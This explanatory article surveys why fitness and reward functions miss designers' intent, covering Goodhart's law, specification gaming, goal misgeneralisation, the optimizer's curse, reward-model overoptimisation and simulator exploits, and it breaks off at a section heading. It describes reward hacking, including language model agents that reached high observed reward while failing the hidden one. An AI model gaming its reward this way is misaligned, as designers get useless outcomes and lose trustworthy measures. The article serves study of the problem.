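# Why fitness and reward functions fail to capture what their designers want

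## What is a fitness function, and what does it stand in for?

A fitness function is a rule that gives each candidate solution a numerical score, so that a computer can compare thousands of candidates and keep the better ones. Engineers have used fitness functions to search for lenses, robot gaits and repairs to faulty computer programs. Researchers who train AI models by trial and error use a similar rule, called a reward function. The score stands in for what the designer wants. Designers have rarely written that down in full, and the score usually misses part of it. A search can then return a candidate that scores very well but is useless to the designer.

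Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, ran into this problem while breeding simulated animals made of jointed blocks, in work he published in 1994. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes his first attempt to evolve walking. Each creature lived for ten simulated seconds on land, with gravity and friction, and its score was its average speed over the ground. Sims hoped for limbs that pushed or bodies that wriggled. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid, and they fell over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which kept them moving for longer.

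A tall creature could score well just by falling over. When a rigid pole of height h topples about its foot, its centre of mass moves h/2 sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of h/20 per second without any muscles, and the speed increases with height. The physics was sound, and the program correctly ranked the creatures by the number Sims had chosen, but he had assumed that whatever moved fast would be walking. To prevent this, he let each creature settle before the measurement began, with friction and muscle forces switched off until its centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go.

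The falling towers come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, who asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for first-hand stories of surprising results and published 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Some concern fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, and others concern bugs in the software or hardware. The rest describe solutions that were better than the experimenter thought possible or that resembled those in nature. The editors wanted a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show that these failures happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen. The editors think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

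### The parts of a search

An optimiser is any procedure that searches candidates for one with a high score. Sims used an evolutionary algorithm, which is an optimiser modelled on breeding. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short video of the results, describes the cycle. The program creates a population of several hundred creatures and tests each one on the task. It keeps the most successful and copies, combines and randomly alters their "genes", which are coded instructions for growing a body. The offspring take the same test, some improve on their parents, and the cycle repeats.

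Horse breeders make a similar selection by eye. A breeder who wanted fast horses would reject one that merely fell over quickly, without needing a rule against it. The fitness function automates the breeder's choice but includes none of the breeder's other knowledge about horses.

Sims's creatures existed only in a simulator, a computed model of the world that calculated how each of them would move. Physics simulators often run much faster than real time, so a researcher can test far more generations than they could with real machines, but the model rarely matches the world exactly.

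In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many AI systems, the candidate is a policy: the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each situation. After each step the reward function gives the agent a number, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total. In the usual notation the value of a policy π is

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything that chance might bring, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

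OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

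A fitness function usually scores a whole trial, while a reward function gives scores during the trial, and their total serves the same purpose. Both are proxy objectives, which are computed scores that the optimiser maximises in place of designer utility. Designer utility is how good an outcome is according to the designer's own preferences, whether or not anyone could write it down.

### How the score and the designer's wishes come apart

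Some notation makes the problem easier to see. Let x be a candidate, such as a creature, a lens or a policy. Let o be an outcome, described fully enough to include everything the designer cares about. Write U(o) for the designer utility of that outcome, and P(o | x) for the probability that candidate x leads to it in the real world. The designer wants the candidate with the highest expected utility:

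V(x) = Σ P(o | x) · U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. The optimiser has access to neither U nor P. It works with a proxy û ("u-hat") and a model world P̂ ("P-hat"), and returns the candidate with the highest value of

V̂(x) = Σ P̂(o | x) · û(o)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the error in a candidate's score, and it splits exactly into two parts:

V̂(x) − V(x) = Σ P̂(o | x) · [û(o) − U(o)] + Σ [P̂(o | x) − P(o | x)] · U(o)

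The part on the left is the error in the objective, which arises when the proxy assigns the wrong value to outcomes. The part on the right is the error in the model, which arises when the simulator assigns outcomes the wrong probabilities. Sims's towers are an example of the first error, because the simulated fall was realistic but should not have earned credit. Sims also encountered the second error, when creatures bred for swimming moved quickly through the water because of accumulated calculation errors.

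Either error alone can change the choice, as in this invented example. A designer wants a robot to cross a room and arrive standing. Arriving standing is worth 10, arriving fallen over is worth 2, and not arriving is worth 0. A careful gait gets the robot across standing 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves it where it started. A lunge gets it across 90 percent of the time, but always fallen over. Now suppose the proxy gives 10 points for any arrival, and the simulated floor has too much grip, so in simulation the lunging robot stays upright whenever it arrives.

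| Objective and world | Careful gait | Lunge | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer utility, real world (U, P) | 8 | 1.8 | Careful gait |
| Proxy, real world (û, P) | 8 | 9 | Lunge |
| Designer utility, simulator (U, P̂) | 8 | 9 | Lunge |
| Proxy, simulator (û, P̂) | 8 | 9 | Lunge |

In each of the three faulty cases, the designer gets a robot worth 1.8 instead of 8. The errors also hide each other. If a designer starts from the bottom row and corrects only the objective or only the simulator, the lunge still wins by 9 to 8. The designer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the part they fixed had never been the problem.

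Not every error does harm. A proxy that doubled every value of U would be wrong everywhere and would still pick the same winner. What matters is whether the order of the candidates changes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this the basis of a formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

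J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ raises one total and lowers the other. They then asked when a proxy is free of such reversals. If the agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random with chosen probabilities, the answer is almost never. The two functions must rank all policies identically, or one of them must rate all policies as equal. Only when the set of available policies is restricted, for instance to a finite list, do useful exceptions appear.

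This standard is demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a single harmful step anywhere violates it, whether or not a search would take that step. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that knowing a pair is hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be good, bad or disastrous. Still, the result shows that without limits on the policies, a designer cannot write a rough approximation of U and be sure that a higher score never means a worse outcome.

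Both kinds of error arise because designers have limited time, knowledge and foresight. According to OpenAI's account of the boat race, designers settle for an objective they can easily measure because it is often difficult or infeasible to specify exactly what an agent should do. Errors in the model more often come from assumptions that designers didn't notice they were making. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic management system whose designers might assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, because the question "simply never occurred" to them.

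### Names for the failure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the oldest and broadest of several overlapping names for this problem, and it covers human institutions as well as machines. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own 1975 remark was narrower. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports his observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

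Krakovna and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down instead. They count the training environment as part of the specification, so their term covers a faulty simulator as well as a faulty reward. An unexpected solution is a failure only if U is low, and they point out that the same inventiveness is welcome when the specification is right. For example, Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the game.

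In reinforcement learning, reward hacking usually means that a policy does well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. Researchers have not agreed on how badly it must do to count as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes using an ordinary starting policy as the benchmark. A function counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy achieved.

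More capable systems still have this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turned a set of small grid-world puzzles into text and gave each one two scores, an observed reward that the agent could see and a hidden reward for what the designer wanted. Frontier language models, with no training on the puzzles, reached high observed reward in several of them while failing on the hidden reward. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not correct the failures. All such experiments are limited because measuring the gap between the two rewards requires writing down the hidden one, which nobody can do completely outside the laboratory.

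### When the score is right and the learned goal is wrong

An agent may pursue the wrong goal even though its reward function was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and from outside it can look the same as a failure caused by a wrong reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

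*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a starker case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that did this correctly. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following the bot and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties.

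Those penalties distinguish this case from reward hacking. The boat in the lagoon had a very high score, while the agent following the false expert had a very low one. A hacked proxy ranks a bad candidate above a good one, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the two get the same score during training. "Fetch the coin" and "run to the end of the level" earned the same reward in every training level, so which one the agent learned depended on the learning method's built-in tendencies and on chance.

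The boundary between the two failures is not perfectly sharp. Training levels where the coin is always in one place are also a model world P̂ that differs from P, so someone who counts the training environment as part of the specification could call the coin case a specification error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a system can have both failures at once, when an imperfect goal also generalises badly.

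The distinction still matters in practice because the fixes differ. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever it touched a monster. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but gave no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so the agent learned to favour shields. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps, so that the agent also experienced a world without monsters, fixed the behaviour without any change to the reward function.

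## Why does optimisation enlarge small errors in an objective?

A fitness function with small errors can score most candidates accurately and still substantially overrate the one the optimiser selects. A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the error favours it, so choosing the highest score selects for both quality and favourable error. The more candidates the optimiser tries, the larger the favourable error it is likely to find.

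### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate. This holds even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

The proof is short. Write V(x) for the true worth of candidate x and V̂(x) for its score, as before. Let w be the candidate with the highest score and b the candidate that is really best. Then

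E[V̂(w)] ≥ E[V̂(b)] = V(b) ≥ E[V(w)]

The first step holds because w has the highest score, whatever the errors are. The second holds because b's score is right on average, and the third because no candidate is worth more than b. So the winner's score is on average at least as high as its worth, and the two are equal only if errors never change which candidate wins. This holds whether the errors are in the objective or in the simulator.

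In Smith and Winkler's illustration, an analyst picks whichever of three options has the highest estimate. All three have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. The effect shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. If the true values are 1 apart, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.54 on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. The original paper gave a much smaller average excess, 0.22, for values 1 apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) attributes the discrepancy to an error in Smith and Winkler's simulation model.

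### Ten candidates and a thousand

A slightly more complex example shows how the curse grows as the search covers more candidates. Suppose the candidates' worth follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's score is its worth plus an error, which follows the same distribution but is independent of the worth.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 3.24 = 4.6. To find out how much of that is real, we need the average worth of a candidate with score s. When worth and error are independent, normal and centred on zero, it is

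E[V | V̂ = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

Here the two variances are equal, so half of any score is worth and half is error.

| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's worth | Worth of the best candidate available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A candidate picked at random has an average error of zero, while the highest-scoring of 1,000 has an average error of 2.3. The designer expects a candidate worth 4.6, gets one worth 2.3, and passes over one worth 3.2. The search was still worth running, since the highest-scoring of 10 was worth only 1.1. Overestimation can occur without a decline in true value, as it does here. The top score becomes more inflated as the search grows, but a higher score still means a better candidate on average.

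If the proxy were worse, with errors that had a standard deviation of 3, the formula implies that error would make up nine tenths of a score on average. The best of 1,000 would score about 10.3 and be worth about 1.0.

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what the analyst believed beforehand. In the example this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the designer still picks the same one. The adjustment improves the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. A candidate that scores 3.0 with an error variance of 1 has an expected worth of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected worth of 2.0 and is the better choice.

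### Errors with heavy tails

The example depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Suppose instead that the scores are exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, and the remaining one triggers a fault that adds a huge amount to its score. This amount varies so widely that, among faulty candidates, the one with the largest addition scores highest. The addition is unrelated to worth, so that candidate is worth 0 on average.

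| Candidates tried | Chance that at least one is faulty | Winner's average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

This proxy is more accurate than the earlier one for almost every candidate. It gives better results when the designer chooses from 10 or 100 candidates, but with 10,000 the result is about as good as a random pick.

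Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this happens. Suppose worth and error are independent, and a designer accepts only candidates that score above some threshold. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as it does for financial returns. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of worth, raising the threshold eventually brings the average worth of the accepted candidates back to the average of all candidates. If the probability of large errors falls faster than any exponential curve, as it does under a bell curve, average worth keeps rising with the threshold, provided worth has no upper limit.

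Their main concern was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. To keep the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The penalty is proportional to the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

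KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, suppose the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the starting policy. A new policy could, once in 100,000 times, give an answer with a reward above a million, and otherwise behave as before. That would raise the average reward by at least 10 with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a bell curve, raising the average by 10 standard deviations would require a divergence of 50 nats.

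The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Rewards for ordinary generated text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would take about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They did not search every possible string, so a more problematic one may exist.

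Light-tailed error is reassuring only if it is independent of worth, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice it is not. In their example, worth follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for every candidate worth less than −1 or more than 1. For the mediocre candidates in between, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The score is unbiased at every level of worth and none of its errors are heavy-tailed, but extreme scores come almost entirely from the mediocre group. As the threshold for acceptance rises, the average worth of the accepted candidates therefore levels off no higher than 1.

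### The rise and fall of learned rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used those labels to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured a decline in the gold score.

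The simpler of their two methods was best-of-n selection, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. This moves the policy away from its starting point by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score starts at 0 and rises at first with slope α. Setting the derivative α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the selected answers are worse than unselected ones.

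For reinforcement learning the formula was R(d) = d(α − β log d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. This extended d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because divergence grows with the logarithm of n.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer's gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions.

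Gao and colleagues attribute the two terms of the formula to different causes. Ordinary noise in the proxy, as in the bell-curve example, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects α. Such noise can't make the gold score fall. They think the fall, and so the β term, comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They liken this to a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out things that people value. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that reward models with apparently light-tailed errors still show a decline because answers with large errors may also tend to be bad.

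Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance and worked much like stopping training early. The experiment measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so any gap between the gold model and what people want would be additional.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

The same pattern has appeared in models newer than GPT-3. Some training methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

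Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the true rewards of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the training data contain M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the average gain in true reward satisfies

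gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data reveal nothing about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the best of many draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K passes that logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to use. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

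Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score reached with each proxy closely followed the square root of log M, which explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with noise-free labels. Growth in proportion to M, or to its square root, fitted much worse. Plain log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The tests covered best-of-n selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, and they leave full policy training and human judges to future work.

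Another 2022 conjecture by Gao and colleagues now looks doubtful. They suggested, on weak evidence, that reward models that predict held-out data equally well would be equally robust to optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason in writing before choosing between two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold model on a fixed set of stories, at every size tested. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing policies, the judges that answered at once produced the better peak result in seven of eight matched comparisons.

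In the training runs, one policy trained by a reasoning judge climbed to a gold rating of 803 on the Elo scale, which is calculated from head-to-head wins, and then fell to 501 by step 460. By that step, a policy trained by the same kind of judge without any special preparation had reached 542. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not have caused the decline, and a follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive. Still, a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of how well it will hold up under optimisation.

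### How bad is a hackable proxy?

All these results describe averages over a particular kind of search. Under the stricter definition of hackability given earlier, a proxy is hackable if it puts even one pair of policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy with no such reversals must rank all policies just as the true reward does, unless one of the two rates them all as equal. This holds for any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with almost no randomness, therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because both sets still contain open sets.

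The reason is easiest to see if the agent can also toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable, so that they share a best policy and a worst one. By mixing these two policies, the agent can reach any total reward between theirs. Under the first reward function, any other policy π earns the same total reward as a mixture that uses the best policy with some probability α. Under the second, it earns the same as a mixture with probability β. If α is larger than β, choose a mixture with a probability halfway between them. The first function ranks π above that mixture and the second ranks it below, which unhackability rules out. A similar reversal occurs if β is larger, so α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies the same way.

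Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable unless the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time then averages 1.5 clean rooms but a proxy reward of only 0.5, while one that cleans just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 for one clean room.

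The theorem does not show how much harm to expect. In the bell-curve example, the proxy fails the test because it puts many pairs of candidates in the wrong order, yet more selection always produced a better winner. Skalse and colleagues note that Alexander Pan and colleagues optimised deliberately flawed proxies in nine settings and found hacking in five.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which criticises the definition of hackability on this ground, proposes measuring harm against two reference points. The baseline value V∅ is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a course of events unrelated to what the designer wants, such as a world whose contents are arranged at random. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

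V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

At η = 0 the agent is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 it has destroyed everything that made the starting situation better than a random one. A robot that knocks over a vase falls only slightly below the baseline. In the paper's worked example, a 48 by 48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 7 does slight harm, while one that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half of the baseline value.

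*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, examines when optimisation leads to outcomes that bad. It considers a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes, and proves that under certain conditions the result is catastrophic unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants. An untrained agent is harmless under the same conditions. A robot with random controls, for example, falls over and stays there. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives better results than either extreme, much as choosing the best value of n does for a learned reward model. The proof assumes that competent pursuit of an unrelated goal does far more damage than incompetence. This is plausible for an agent that can rearrange much of the world,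 but it does not hold for a simulated creature that can do nothing worse than fall over.

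## How does an optimiser exploit the errors of a simulator?

An optimiser exploits errors in a simulator just as it exploits errors in an objective, by keeping the candidates that score higher because of them. The causes of these errors range from rounding in the arithmetic to flying conditions that nobody simulated.

### Energy from arithmetic

A physics simulator calculates motion in small steps of time. Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, which takes the speed and acceleration at the start of each step and assumes that they stay the same until the end:

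new position = old position + speed × Δt

new speed = old speed + acceleration × Δt

Here Δt is the length of the step. Real acceleration changes during the step, so every step adds a small error. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, the errors do not cancel out. Each step multiplies the part's energy by

1 + (2πnΔt)²

where n is the number of swings per second. Suppose each step lasts a thousandth of a second. A limb that swings once a second then gains about 4 percent in energy every second, which a researcher might never notice. A limb that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 50 every second.

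This is why, as Lehman and colleagues report, the method worked well for typical motion but failed for creatures that quickly twitched small body parts. The twitching gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures bred for jumping benefited from a separate fault in the collision code, which threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. Sims (1994) warned in his technical paper on the creatures that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures".

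Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of several materials instead of the rigid blocks that Sims had used. To save computation, their simulator chose the time step according to the robot's body. It used shorter steps for bodies with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and longer steps for small bodies. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time step so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then corrected their position by pushing them upwards, and repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

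The push added energy that the robot had not supplied. A real object sinking into a springy floor does work against the floor on the way down, and gets back at most that much energy. The simulated cells sank without doing that work. A cell falling at one metre per second sinks a millimetre in a time step of a thousandth of a second, and a centimetre in a step ten times as long. If the upward force is proportional to depth, as in many physics engines, the energy it supplies grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step yields a hundred times as much.

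Because the time step depended on the body, a change to the body could make the simulator less accurate. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the step.

A different numerical fault affected the work of Robert Feldt, a Swedish software engineer who in 1997 tried to evolve control programs for a system that stops landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the braking pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A program received penalties if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the force in the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the pilot slowed at more than 2.8 g, or the pull on the hook exceeded what the aircraft's structure could bear (Feldt, 1998, *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*). A perfect program had a total penalty of zero.

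Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but according to Lehman and colleagues, almost perfect programs appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were creating a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as a mileage counter does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded almost no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Three of the four penalties depended on force, so a brake violent enough to wreck the aircraft could count as a very gentle one.

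Later results show how implausible those early scores were. In the experiment Feldt published in 1998, the best of 80 evolved programs failed 392 of 10,000 simulated landings, and the average program failed about 1,300. Feldt wanted to combine different programs and let them vote, so that the others could outvote a faulty one. But voting does not protect against an error in the simulator that scored them all, and Feldt called this shared test environment "a single point of failure".

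### Formulas outside their range

An optimiser can exploit an error in a simulator's formula even when the simulator's arithmetic is correct. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy structure of carbon resembling the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists supplied a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an optimiser searched for the arrangement with the lowest energy. Lehman and colleagues report that it put all the atoms at the same point in space.

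Punch's colleagues may have used a different formula, but a textbook one, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

V(r) = A·exp(−Br) − C/r⁶

where A, B and C are positive constants fitted to the material. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances the formula behaves sensibly, and atoms that come too close repel each other. But as r approaches zero the repulsion levels off at A, while the attraction grows 64-fold each time the distance halves. Below a certain distance the calculated energy therefore falls without limit.

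Putting every atom in the same place also applies the error to every pair of atoms. A buckyball's 60 atoms have 90 bonds between neighbours, but when all 60 are at a single point, all 1,770 pairs are at distance zero.

Testing a model against carbon's natural structures would not reveal such an error, because real atoms never come that close together. Gao and colleagues suspected a similar cause when their reward models failed on answers unlike any in the training data. The physicists changed their model to prevent atoms from overlapping, and Punch's team ran the search again. It returned another very low-energy arrangement, which violated a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

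### Speeds that nobody simulated

A simulator can also mislead when all its calculations are correct. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at MIT, used an airflow analysis program to optimise the cross-sections of wings. In one test, he started from the RAE-2822, a well-known section for aircraft that fly close to the speed of sound, and optimised it for the lowest drag at Mach 0.74 (74 percent of the speed of sound) with lift held constant.

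At that speed, the air over the original wing becomes supersonic and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which causes drag. The optimiser, which could vary 40 shape parameters, removed the shock. The drag coefficient, a measure of drag that adjusts for speed and wing size, fell 37 percent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112.

Drela then calculated the drag at other speeds. The new wing had a slight bump halfway along its upper surface and a flattened area in front of the bump. At Mach 0.74, the bump slowed the air gradually. At lower speeds, the air accelerated strongly over the flattened area and formed a strong shock, so the drag was considerably higher than on the original wing. At higher speeds, the air accelerated past the bump and formed a strong shock there too. The wing had improved only around Mach 0.74, the only speed the optimiser had tested.

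The effect was more extreme on a wing section that Drela had designed by traditional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. On such a slow wing, the smooth layer of air next to the surface separates from it and rejoins it further back, leaving a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. The air mixes as it rejoins, which causes drag. The optimiser added a bump that filled the bubble, but the bubble moves away from the bump when the wing's lift changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed an even larger bubble. At higher lift, the bump made friction rise rapidly and led to an early stall.

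Giving the optimiser more shape parameters made this worse. Drag at the tested condition fell by more than a tenth, but the range of conditions in which the wing outperformed the original shrank almost to nothing. Drela responded by adding conditions to the objective.

| Wing | Conditions tested | Bumps | Performance over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-powered | 1 | 1 | Considerably worse than the original |
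| Human-powered | 2 | 2 | Still worse |
| Human-powered | 6 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, apart from the effects of the bumps |
| Near the speed of sound | 1 | 1 | Better around Mach 0.74, worse at lower speeds |
| Near the speed of sound | 2 | 2 | No improvement above Mach 0.74 |
| Near the speed of sound | 4 | 4 | Better than the original |

The optimiser added one bump to the wing for every condition tested. Drela thinks not even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen the wing with six bumps. He concluded that the number of tested conditions has to grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters, because extra parameters allow finer features, which need closely spaced tests to control them. This takes a lot of computation, since every condition requires its own airflow calculation. Using fewer parameters reduces the computation but may exclude the best designs,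 and a designer can't tell in advance how many to allow.

Other engineers have reached workable designs by testing more conditions. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* reports achieving low drag at the design speed, without extra drag at lower speeds, by limiting the drag at a second speed. *Airfoil Optimization Using Practical Aerodynamic Design Requirements* used 18 conditions to design a wing section for a hypothetical aircraft.

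Drela blamed the way he had posed the problem, since the optimiser had correctly solved the one it was given. His airflow program was sound, but the model world P̂ contained only one speed, while a real aircraft flies at many. This could equally be called an error in the objective, because Drela corrected it by adding drag at other speeds to the score.

### A model taken to be exact

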